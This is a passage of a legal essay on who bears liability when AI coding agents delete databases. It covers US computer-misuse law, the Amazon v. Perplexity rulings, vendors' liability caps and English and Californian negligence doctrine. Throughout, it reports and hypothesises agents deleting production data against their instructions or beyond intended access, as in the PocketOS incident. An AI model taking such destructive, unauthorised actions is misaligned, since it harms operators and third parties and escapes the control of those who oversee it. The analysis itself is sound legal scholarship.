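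Yao's claim is therefore better read narrowly, as a good reason not to hold an operator who set only the goal automatically liable for every step the agent chooses, but not as an excuse for careless decisions about access and supervision. If liability depends on those decisions, the company that reviewed every command can use its reviews as evidence of care. The claim is strongest where the product gave the operator no real chance to see or refuse the step. Even then, a California statute, AB 316, bars vendors and operators from using a defence that rests only on the AI having acted autonomously.

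### Authorisation under computer-misuse law

The main American statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and victims can sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police sergeant who used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarises the decision as holding that people exceed their authorised access when they enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or databases, but not when they use permitted information for an improper purpose. The sergeant had therefore broken his department's rules but not the Act.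 The Court left open whether a contract or policy can put an area off limits, or only a technical barrier can. That question is unsettled for an agent whose token opens the production database but whose instructions forbid touching it.

*Van Buren* concerned obtaining information. A separate part of the Act makes it an offence to intentionally cause damage without authorisation, and damage includes making data unavailable. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had deleted backups before leaving his employer, even though his job gave him the access and sometimes required him to delete files. The court considered whether he had permission to do the damage, so permission to enter a system does not always include permission to destroy what is in it. But an operator whose agent deletes a database by mistake did not intend any damage,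 so this offence would rarely fit the incidents described so far.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* also raised the question of whose permission counts. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Ropes & Gray report that Amazon had refused Perplexity's AI products access to its store before Comet's release, and that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

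On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) says the judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which a company used Facebook's site on behalf of Facebook's users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Amazon had not authorised the access, and that it made no difference whether the account holders had authorised it.

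The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the browser on the user's computer fetches a page from Amazon, and the assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions for navigating the site, which the assistant carries out in the browser. Because Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, the judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon. They ruled out the assistant because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary users criminally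 liable, and courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the defendant.

The court decided who was accessing Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether a user's permission overrides a platform's. That may leave users exposed to claims from Amazon. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this question in a comment published with McCarthy's analysis, and points to a footnote in which the court confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including negligence law. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary order, the judges assessed only how likely Amazon was to succeed.

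Many coding agents work much like Comet, with the model on the vendor's servers and the program that sends commands to the host on the programmer's machine. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the operator of such an agent, not the vendor, accesses the host. The result could differ for an agent that runs in the vendor's cloud and connects to the host directly. Cooley notes that greater autonomy, or closer control by the AI company, might also change the analysis.

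Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the rogue actions and unintended consequences of AI agents (MLex, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected the request and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. The access issue could still return, because the August ruling rests on one description of how the servers communicate.

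### One deletion in three versions

A programmer at the booking company asks an agent to reduce storage costs, and the agent deletes the database that holds the shops' appointments.

**Both the instruction and the access allow the deletion.** The programmer believes the shops have moved to a new database and tells the agent to delete the old one by name, which the agent's token permits. A human employee given the same instruction would have had actual authority, and the company cannot disown the deletion any more than if the programmer had typed the command. Under Yao's framework this is close to pure tool use, because a person chose the harmful step. The CFAA does not prohibit the deletion either, because the company was entitled to enter its own account and delete its own database. The company's permission largely defeats any complaint it might make against the vendor that the agent exceeded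 its instructions. But that permission does not bind the shops, which can still argue that the programmer should have checked whether anyone was using the database.

**The access allows it but the instruction forbids it.** The programmer has told the agent to leave production alone, but the agent's token still gives it access. A human employee who did the same would have lacked actual authority but would probably still have been acting within the scope of employment, because the deletion was a bad way of doing the assigned work. The employer would be vicariously liable to the shops and could discipline the employee. With software, the shops would have to show that the company itself was careless. The instruction may help them, because it suggests that the company foresaw the danger and left the access in place anyway. Yao would apply the control test, count the missing confirmation against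 the vendor, and count the token against the company if it knew what the token allowed. Computer-misuse law adds little, since the host had authorised the account and nobody intended the damage. If the company had banned agents from production and the programmer had ignored the ban, a court might have to decide the question that *Van Buren* left open.

**The operator allows the deletion, but the owner of the data does not.** This time the company wants the old records gone and confirms the deletion, although the shops had a right to keep them. ("Owner" here means whoever has the right to decide what happens to the data, since legal systems differ on whether data can be property.) The agent did what its operator asked, but that is no defence against the shops, because a principal cannot give an agent a permission that the principal does not have. Yao's confirmation step does not help the shops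 either. Under the fourth question, the deletion counts as one that affects third parties, but the product then asks the company, rather than the shops, to confirm it.

Whether the company also broke computer-misuse law depends on whose system held the records. If they were in the company's own account, the host had authorised its access, and the shops would have to claim for breach of contract or negligence. If a shop instead kept the database in its own cloud account and had lent the company a credential for adding appointments, the relevant permission would be the shop's. A company that knowingly used the credential to wipe the records could face a claim for intentional damage, even if the credential technically allowed deletion. If the agent ran on the company's computer, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that the company, not the agent's vendor, accessed the shop's system.

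## How contracts and terms of service move the loss

Companies that sell models, agents and hosting can make customers accept responsibility for an agent as a condition of opening an account, without waiting for courts to decide whether the agent's acts count as its operator's. Burgess observes that users often agree to such terms once, long ago and with little thought. The agreement still makes them responsible for safe use and leaves the provider responsible only for serious bugs.

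### What the vendors' terms provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover business use of its models and tools. They took effect on 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents. Businesses that buy from OpenAI accept a Services Agreement. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products, and these rules prevail if they conflict with the agreement.

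Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, uses its *Terms of Service* for people who sign up on their own and its *Master Services Agreement* for businesses. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026) dates the last major change to the individual terms to August 2026. SpaceX has since acquired Anysphere, and Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November.

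| | Anthropic, business | OpenAI, business | Anysphere, individuals | Anysphere, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2025 | Agreement May 2025; service terms November 2026 | August 2026 | In force after the November 2026 renaming |
| Responsible for the agent's actions | Customer, for all activity under its account | Customer, who must also oversee the agent | User, if code runs without review | Customer, if code runs without review |
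| Promise about performance | None ("as is") | Works materially as documented | None ("as is") | Works substantially as documented |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, and any loss of data, revenue or profits |
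| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims | None | Intellectual-property claims |

ConductAtlas dates OpenAI's rule on agents to 30 September 2026. The rule covers "dots", OpenAI's autonomous agents, and "related agentic features", which probably include a coding agent. Under the rule, users decide what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and they are responsible for what it does. OpenAI therefore holds the user responsible even when the layers of permission conflict, for example when an agent deletes a database that it could access but had been instructed to leave alone.

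Anysphere's most specific clause applies to customers who let Cursor run code without asking for confirmation. They assume all the risks, including outages and data loss. In a case like PocketOS's, the outcome could depend on the approval settings, which Crane did not describe. If PocketOS had switched on automatic execution, the clause would cover the deletion almost word for word. If Cursor should have asked for confirmation and didn't, a business customer could argue that the product did not work as documented. Crane's complaint about advertised guardrails would not be enough for this argument, because Anysphere's promise refers to its manuals and technical guides, not its marketing.

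Such a clause is easier to defend when the customer made a real choice. It would be harder to defend in a product that runs commands without prompts by default, as Claude Code now does with its automated check. Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for everything done under their accounts and for deciding when a person should review the output, whether or not they made such a choice.

Sometimes the party that suffers the loss has no contract with the vendor. Anthropic's consumer terms apply to Claude Code when it is used through a Free, Pro or Max plan. If a programmer at the booking company uses a personal subscription for work, the programmer has a contract with Anthropic but the employer may not.

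The exclusions can matter more than the caps. Lawyers distinguish direct losses, which follow naturally from a breach of contract, from indirect or consequential losses, which depend on the customer's particular circumstances. The cost of restoring a deleted database is probably direct, while the profit a shop would have made from lost bookings is often indirect. OpenAI's exclusion leaves room to claim the restoration cost. Anthropic lists lost data among the indirect losses, so it and a customer could dispute whether the direct cost of restoring the data can still be claimed. Anysphere's business contract excludes loss of data, revenue or profits "whether direct or indirect", which avoids that dispute.

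*Agent Liability and Insurance* (Vaughan, 2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance, which found that most technology contracts exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and consequential damages. Vaughan points out that these are the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause.

Customers who try an early version of a product have even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for beta services at $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. OpenAI and Anysphere accept no liability for theirs.

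### Indemnities for copyright but not for outages

All three vendors promise to defend business customers against claims that the vendor's products infringe intellectual property, but none of their standard contracts makes the same promise for deleted data or interrupted service. If an agent copies protected code into the booking company's software and the copyright holder sues, the vendor may have to pay the whole award, because the liability caps do not apply to indemnities. The company has no indemnity if the agent deletes the shops' bookings.

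One likely reason is that copyright claims often arise from the model's training material, which the vendor chose and the customer cannot inspect, whereas a deletion depends partly on the access the operator gave the agent. Competition probably played a part too. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes Anthropic adding a protection that other AI vendors already offered. State of AI reports that only 33% of AI vendors offered an intellectual-property indemnity as standard in March 2025, a finding it attributes to the contract-data company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre.

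OpenAI's Services Agreement also requires customers to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to applications they build on its services. Suppose the booking company built its own agent on an OpenAI model, and the shops sued OpenAI over a deletion. The company would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, with no cap. The clause makes no exception for claims that result from OpenAI's own carelessness, though a court might infer one. But if the company made a claim against OpenAI for a faulty service, it could normally recover no more than a year's fees.

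Anthropic requires less of its customers, who must cover claims about the data they supply and about prohibited uses, except to the extent that a claim results from Anthropic's own wilful misconduct or breach of the law. Some smaller vendors require more, such as Cloudship, whose *Terms of Service* require customers to cover claims arising from "actions taken by your infrastructure agents".

### Shared responsibility in the cloud

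Hosts have long divided security work with their customers under the shared responsibility model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), an analysis by Dave Vellante and Krista Case, many early customers thought AWS would protect whatever they stored with it, and Amazon taught them that the host secures the cloud while customers secure what they put in it. The booking company's host would therefore look after the buildings, machines and storage software. The company would decide who can log in, what each token allows, and whether to keep a separate backup.

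Under this division, the customer is normally responsible for a deletion made with a valid token. Host contracts increasingly make this explicit for agents. CloudStation's *Terms and Conditions* hold account holders responsible for the actions of AI agents they create or configure. Host Hunters' *Updates to legal terms* reproduces a notice from the hosting company Vercel. Vercel's marketplace terms now count third-party tools as authorised users whose actions bind the customer.

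Railway's *Customer Agreement* (2026) dates from 29 January, three months before the PocketOS deletion. Railway's summary of its standard terms lists limits on warranties and a cap on damages. Large customers can get more protection under Railway's *Enterprise Agreement*, which includes reciprocal indemnities for "third-party damages" as well as intellectual-property claims. That phrase might cover a claim by the shops, depending on how the contract defines it.

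The shared responsibility model divides tasks but does not determine who pays when one goes wrong. It assumes that the host gives customers controls they can use. PocketOS was responsible for choosing its token's permissions, but Railway had not made the choice obvious. Abdelwahab adds that most of Railway's protections against accidental deletion were in the dashboard and command-line tool, while agents tend to work through the API. A customer used to the dashboard could therefore have expected a safeguard that did not apply to its agent's API calls.

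Vellante and Case argue that agents need a broader model of "shared accountability". The cloud model divides work by infrastructure layer, whereas an agent's authority is spread across a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. They want the companies in that chain to agree on what each may do, which of them can halt an agent, how to work out afterwards what happened, and who bears the cost.

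One way to divide responsibility is Burgess's Downstream Principle, which makes whoever accepts an instruction or a service responsible for accepting it. The tool vendor would be responsible for a product that runs the model's command, the host for allowing the command, and the operator for choosing to use this setup. But terms of service can override this division, so a new division would change little until companies wrote it into their contracts, and the companies that draft them benefit from the current terms.

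### Who pays for a $600,000 loss

Suppose an agent deletes the booking company's live database. Its 300 shops lose $2,000 each, or $600,000 in total, and the company must compensate them in full. It pays $40 a month for the agent and $200 a month for hosting, and both contracts cap liability at a year's fees. The company has no contract with the model developer, which deals only with the tool vendor. If both caps are paid in full, the loss falls as follows:

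| Party | Pays | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool vendor | $480 | 0.08% |
| Host | $2,400 | 0.40% |
| Model developer | $0 | 0% |
| Booking company | $597,120 | 99.52% |

Even this result is optimistic for the company, which must first show that the vendor and the host each broke their contract or were otherwise liable. The vendor and host could then argue that compensation for the shops' lost sales is an indirect loss or a loss of profits, which their terms exclude. If both succeed, the company bears the full $600,000.

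The caps depend on the price of the service, not on the harm it could cause. If the company paid ten times as much for both services, it would still bear $571,200. Under a six-month cap like the one in Anysphere's individual terms, the tool vendor would owe only $240.

The booking company can cap its liability to its own customers in the same way. If each shop pays it $600 a year and their contract caps its liability at that amount, it owes the shops $180,000 in total. After recovering $2,880 from its suppliers, it bears $177,120. The shops, which had no control over the agent, bear the remaining $420,000, which is most of the loss.

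A claim against the model developer would have to rest on negligence or product liability, because the developer's contract is with the tool vendor. OpenAI, for example, supplied models to Cursor under a contract whose end it announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*.

Anysphere's business contract gives model developers some protection because it disclaims warranties on behalf of its model and cloud suppliers. But its liability cap covers only the customer, Anysphere and their affiliates, and another clause denies other third parties rights under the contract. An independent developer such as Anthropic therefore probably could not rely on the cap, while SpaceXAI could because the contract names it as an affiliate. What a customer can recover from the developer may depend on whether the developer belongs to Anysphere's corporate group.

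### Limits on what the terms can do

The host's cap does not limit what the shops can claim from the host, because they never agreed to it. But if the shops recovered the whole $600,000, the host could pass some or all of the loss to the booking company through contribution or an indemnity.

Some contracts lift their limits on liability in cases of gross negligence, which means conduct that falls far short of ordinary care. In OpenAI's Services Agreement, gross negligence removes both the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses, but in Anysphere's business contract it removes only the cap, so lost data and profits remain excluded. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but they limit its liability only as far as the law allows. California law governs those terms for most customers outside Europe, and a California statute bars contracts from excusing a party's own fraud, wilful injury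 or violation of law. Many American courts also refuse to enforce advance releases from gross negligence. This is one reason customers allege gross negligence, as Delta Air Lines did against the security company CrowdStrike.

Gross negligence is difficult to prove. A customer in PocketOS's position might cite a similar deletion that Railway's staff had handled eleven days earlier, and Railway could answer that its documentation warned of the risk. Even if a court found that Railway should have acted sooner, it might not find that Railway fell far short of ordinary care.

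Courts can also refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable. In the United States this usually requires both an unfair process, such as a hidden term or no chance to bargain, and a harshly one-sided result. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* notes that OpenAI's consumer liability cap, which can be as low as $100, may be open to this challenge. A freelance programmer would have a better chance than a company with its own lawyers, because courts expect businesses to look after their own interests.

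Even a valid claim may not be worth bringing. According to ConductAtlas, Cursor's individual terms now require users to sue in one of two Texas counties, within one year for federal claims and two years for state claims. Anthropic sends disputes to an arbitrator in San Francisco or Dublin. Both companies prohibit class actions, so customers with small claims can't share the cost of a case. A company entitled to $480 could easily spend more than that on legal advice before filing a claim.

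### Whether the vendors' terms are reasonable

Anysphere states in its individual terms that it would not offer the service without the limits on its liability. The price argument for these limits is serious, because a vendor that charges each customer $480 a year cannot pay for many losses of $600,000. If one customer in 10,000 had such a loss each year, full cover would add $60 to each customer's annual bill, before legal and administrative costs. If the rate were one in 500, it would add $1,200. Nobody has published a reliable rate for such incidents, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

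A vendor cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose agent or see everything its customers have connected to it. The same product might edit a student's homework or run a company's payroll. If the vendor covered all losses at a single price, operators who restricted their agents would subsidise those who did not.

This argument is strongest where the operator made an informed choice, as Grigorev did when he turned off the permission prompts and put two websites in one setup. It is weaker where the vendor or host designed the control badly, such as when a confirmation prompt fails to appear or it is unclear what a token allows.

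Small operators also have little chance to bargain. OpenAI says it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners. Anysphere's business contract lets an individually agreed order form override the standard terms, so a large buyer can ask for a higher liability cap. A three-person company that pays by card each month must usually accept the standard terms or choose another provider. Switching may not help much, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere limit their liability in similar ways, and Treude found the same allocation of responsibility to users across nine coding tools.

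The copyright indemnities could be a model for a compromise. OpenAI's protection for API customers does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, and Anysphere's indemnity has a similar condition. A vendor could likewise cover operational damage, up to a fixed amount, for customers who keep its confirmation prompts on and restrict the agent's access. Operators would remain responsible for the permissions they chose, and the vendor would pay when its own safeguards failed.

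## When negligence law holds each party responsible

The liability caps in the tool vendor's and the host's contracts do not bind the shops that lost their bookings. But the shops have no contract of their own, so they would usually have to sue in negligence. They would have to show duty, breach and causation, and also that the law allows recovery for the kind of loss they suffered.

Few disputes about AI have reached the courts, so much of the guidance consists of lawyers' predictions. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on unintended harm drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It concludes that English law can deal with most such cases as it stands. The statement does not bind courts, but it may influence them.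 Whittaker, who advised on it, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

### Duty of care

The operator is the easiest party to hold to a duty of care. Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and that published incidents have put deployers on notice. After the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deletions, an operator would struggle to argue that the loss of a live database was unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted exactly what its agent would do.

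Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because software is not a legal person. The booking company can still be vicariously liable for its programmer, for example if the programmer approved the deletion without reading it. A negligence claim fails if everyone took reasonable care and the agent still made a mistake.

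Some duties are stricter because they are non-delegable, meaning the party that owes them cannot pass them on. Hospitals owe one to their patients, and employers owe one to their staff. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives work on a highway that endangers road users as another example. The taskforce's example is a National Health Service trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust is liable even if it took all reasonable steps, and must then seek a contribution from the tool's developer. The same reasoning would apply to a hospital whose agent deleted medication records, if a patient received the wrong dose as a result.

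The booking company probably owes the shops no such duty. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law*, describe these duties as rare and give prisons, care homes and schools as other examples. They cite *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which the Supreme Court set out when a party remains liable for a contractor's negligence. The law is less clear when an AI tool makes an error without anyone having been negligent.

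Whether a tool vendor owes a duty of care depends largely on how specialised its product is. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the taskforce's example of a tool for reading medical scans. The tool's developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. A coding agent is less specialised, but its vendor knows that it runs commands on live systems. Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts is evidence that users miss errors. A duty to the operator's customers would be harder to establish, because English courts are reluctant to recognise duties to an open-ended class of people.

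The taskforce also suggests that a vendor is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has released updates to reduce risks. A&O Shearman concede that this could discourage vendors from fixing problems. But they expect vendors to be more afraid of withholding a fix, since that makes harm more likely and may put them in breach if a court finds a duty anyway. Vendors of coding agents have little choice in practice, because they release updates constantly to stay competitive.

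The taskforce counts hosting suppliers among the parties in an AI supply chain, but a host's duty would rest on general negligence principles. A host that only runs a valid command resembles a bystander, and negligence law seldom holds bystanders liable for harm that others do. The shops would have a stronger case if they challenged the host's own decisions, such as what its tokens allow or how quickly it erases a volume.

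Model developers have the most protection. The taskforce thinks they are unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model, because such a model has so many uses. This argument fits coding poorly, because OpenAI trains models specifically to write code and has tested how often they attempt destructive actions. It could hardly call a deletion unforeseeable, though the tests would also help it show that it took care.

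If courts do protect model developers, the tool vendor is in what A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle". It may have to compensate its customers or the people they serve, and its contract with the developer may not let it recover the money.

### Misuse and interacting agents

English law does not usually require anyone to stop a stranger from doing harm. One exception covers a defendant who created the "source of danger" that the stranger used. The taskforce considers it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable on this basis for releasing a system without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm it could do if misused. It expects such cases to be rare, and the more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that a developer might also be liable if it had the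 power to prevent the misuse and should have used it.

The taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison, because misuse of a model could do far more widespread damage. They cite *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which a shipbroker had sold a ship knowing it would probably end up in a dangerous Bangladeshi breaking yard. The Court of Appeal found the claim against the broker arguable and allowed it to proceed, but did not decide whether the broker was liable.

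This exception would matter most when a stranger persuades an agent to do damage, as in Shapira and colleagues' study. The taskforce takes a much stricter view of harm that an AI system causes while acting autonomously. In a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons, it considers it "highly likely" that the developer or deployer would be liable, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The outcome would depend on what the system can do, how autonomous it is and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

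Pinsent Masons conclude that greater autonomy makes the developer more likely to be liable, but A&O Shearman report that the taskforce concedes courts may find it hard to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless they develop the law. Both may be right, because autonomy makes it more foreseeable that something will go wrong but harder to connect a particular loss to a particular careless decision.

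The difficulty is greatest when several agents interact, and the taskforce does not fully settle how the law applies there. Suppose the booking company's agent tells the host's support agent that a storage volume looks unused, and the support agent deletes it. Each company may have given its agent sensible instructions and tested it properly. The shops would then have to show that one of the companies should have anticipated what the two agents might do together.

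A pending American case concerns a developer's safeguards more directly. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including the Hugging Face incident. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Even if California wins, the judgment may not settle what a developer owes a private company that lost its data.

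### Breach of the duty

A party breaches its duty if it does less than a reasonable party would have done. Courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. If the booking company has a one in 500 chance each year of a $600,000 loss, the expected loss is $1,200 a year. If a separate backup would prevent most of that loss for $240 a year, a company without one would have trouble defending itself.

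According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce says that professionals who use AI are likely to be negligent if they don't check whether a system suits the task or don't have a person oversee its output. This advice is mainly about people such as doctors and lawyers, but a court could expect similar care from a programmer who gives an agent access to a live database.

An operator might reply that many programmers turn off approval prompts or approve them by default. In England, professionals can defend a practice if a reasonable body of their profession would have followed it. American courts usually treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, an appeals court held a tug owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. The court ruled this way even though few tug owners supplied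 radios.

The taskforce also warns that professionals may be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. For agents, this could mean a duty to use an automated check. Anthropic's check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, so an operator who relied on its own staff to read every prompt might one day have to justify that choice.

Whether the vendor acted reasonably depends on what it knew. If its own figures show that users approve almost every request, a court may not accept a confirmation prompt as a sufficient safeguard against deleting a production database. Railway could point to the warning in its documentation that deletions through the API were permanent, but that defence is weaker if it could easily have delayed deletions.

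Railway extended its deletion delay to the API a week after the PocketOS deletion, which suggests that it could have done so earlier. An American court would probably not let a claimant use that change to prove negligence. Federal courts and most states exclude evidence of later repairs for this purpose, so that companies can fix hazards without creating evidence against themselves. But a claimant can use the repair to rebut a defendant's claim that the precaution was impossible. The earlier exchange on Railway's support forum would be more useful, because it shows what the staff knew at the time.

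The standard of care is less clear for model developers, since no known training method eliminates destructive actions. A court would probably look at how the developer tested the model, what it warned customers about, and how it responded to reports of deleted files. A&O Shearman notes that most established developers have extensive safeguards, which may be enough to meet that standard.

### Causation

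Under the usual "but for" test, a defendant's carelessness caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Several parties can meet this test at once. PocketOS, Cursor and Railway could each have prevented the loss of the live database, so none of them could avoid liability merely by blaming the others.

A vendor might argue that the operator's click on "yes" was the real cause of the damage. A later human act can break the chain of causation, but usually only if it was unforeseeable, and a vendor can foresee a click that its users make almost every time.

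It is much harder to prove what a different model would have done. A&O Shearman report that the taskforce suggests simulations with different inputs or guardrails. Suppose experts rerun the booking company's task 100 times in a copy of its systems, with these results:

| Version tested | Runs in which the agent deletes the database | Share of deletions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 30 | – |
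| With the vendor's automated check switched on | 3 | 90% |
| With a model trained more carefully | 20 | 33% |

A civil claimant has to show that the defendant's negligence more likely than not caused the harm. The check would probably have prevented this deletion, so the shops can prove causation against a vendor that negligently left it out. They cannot prove it against the model developer, because better training would have had only a one in three chance of preventing the deletion. A developer could therefore cause a third of all such deletions through careless training and still win every case.

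English courts have sometimes relaxed the test for causation. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), nobody could prove scientifically which employer's asbestos had made a worker ill, so the House of Lords held that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. That approach would help the shops' claim against the developer, but courts have not applied it outside personal injury.

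A second exception, material contribution to damage, covers harm that several careless parties cause together when no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. Mishcon de Reya report that the taskforce sees no reason in principle not to apply it to AI. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the taskforce's example of two plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, whose waste together pushes a river's pollution over a threshold. Suppose, similarly, that a shared database service fails above 8,000 requests a second, and faulty agents at three companies each send 5,000. One company's requests would not have brought the service down, but any two companies' requests would have. All three companies would escape liability under a strict "but for" test, whereas material contribution would allow a claim against each.

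If a defendant failed to keep the logs that would have settled the matter, an English court may draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously.

### The Californian ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted as AB 316). This wording covers the operator, the tool vendor and the model developer. It may not cover a host that only received the agent's command, unless the host used AI itself.

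California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of this defence succeeding. Its nearest example was Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars.

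Business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted section addresses this concern with a subdivision, missing from the committee's version, that lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability, and "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". Under the section, the booking company cannot argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that no reasonable operator would have expected the deletion, or that the host was mostly to blame.

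The shops must still prove every element of their claim, so AB 316 makes less difference than its subject suggests. It may matter more when a court divides the fault. A software agent is probably not a "person or entity", so a jury could not assign it 30% of the fault and leave the shops unable to recover that share of their damages.

### Recoverable loss

Even a claimant who proves duty, breach and causation may lose because of the rule on pure economic loss. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a nearby steelworks. The steelmaker recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal. It could not recover the profit on four further batches that it had no power to melt. The power cut caused that loss too, but the loss did not follow from damage to the steelmaker's property.

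Courts give two main reasons for the rule. First, a small mistake can interrupt business for thousands of people, who lose money and whose customers may lose money too, so liability could be almost unlimited. Second, businesses can protect themselves through contracts, and a negligence claim would upset the bargain they made. The second reason is weaker for a small shop that had no chance to negotiate and did not know which host its supplier used.

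Most losses from an outage, such as the shops' missed sales, are of this kind. If an agent deletes the shops' appointment records, the shops can at least argue that it damaged their property. That argument is uncertain because data may not count as property and the records were on someone else's machines. The rule does not apply where an outage injures someone, as in the hospital example.

Both English and American law have exceptions. In England, according to Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, the claimant generally needs a "special relationship" with a defendant who voluntarily assumed responsibility towards the claimant. The shops may have such a relationship with the booking company, but probably not with a host or model developer they never dealt with.

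California also looks for a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), its Supreme Court let a restaurant recover profits it lost when a contractor was late renovating the building, even though the landlord had hired the contractor. The contractor knew whose business the work would affect. In 2019, the same court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers after a gas leak drove residents out of the area. A tool vendor whose agent happens to interrupt a booking service looks more like the gas company than the contractor, because the vendor doesn't know which shops rely on the service.

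### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The dispute between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike tests many of these rules on a single failure that affected many firms, although it does not involve an AI agent. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software, which crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta estimated its loss at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million in fuel savings, according to Stempel's longer version of the same report.

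CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta's contract with CrowdStrike capped damages and excluded consequential losses. In October 2024 Delta sued in Georgia for breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass and a defective product, among other claims. According to NBC Philadelphia, CrowdStrike replied that Georgia's economic loss rule prevents a customer from turning a breach of contract into a negligence claim.

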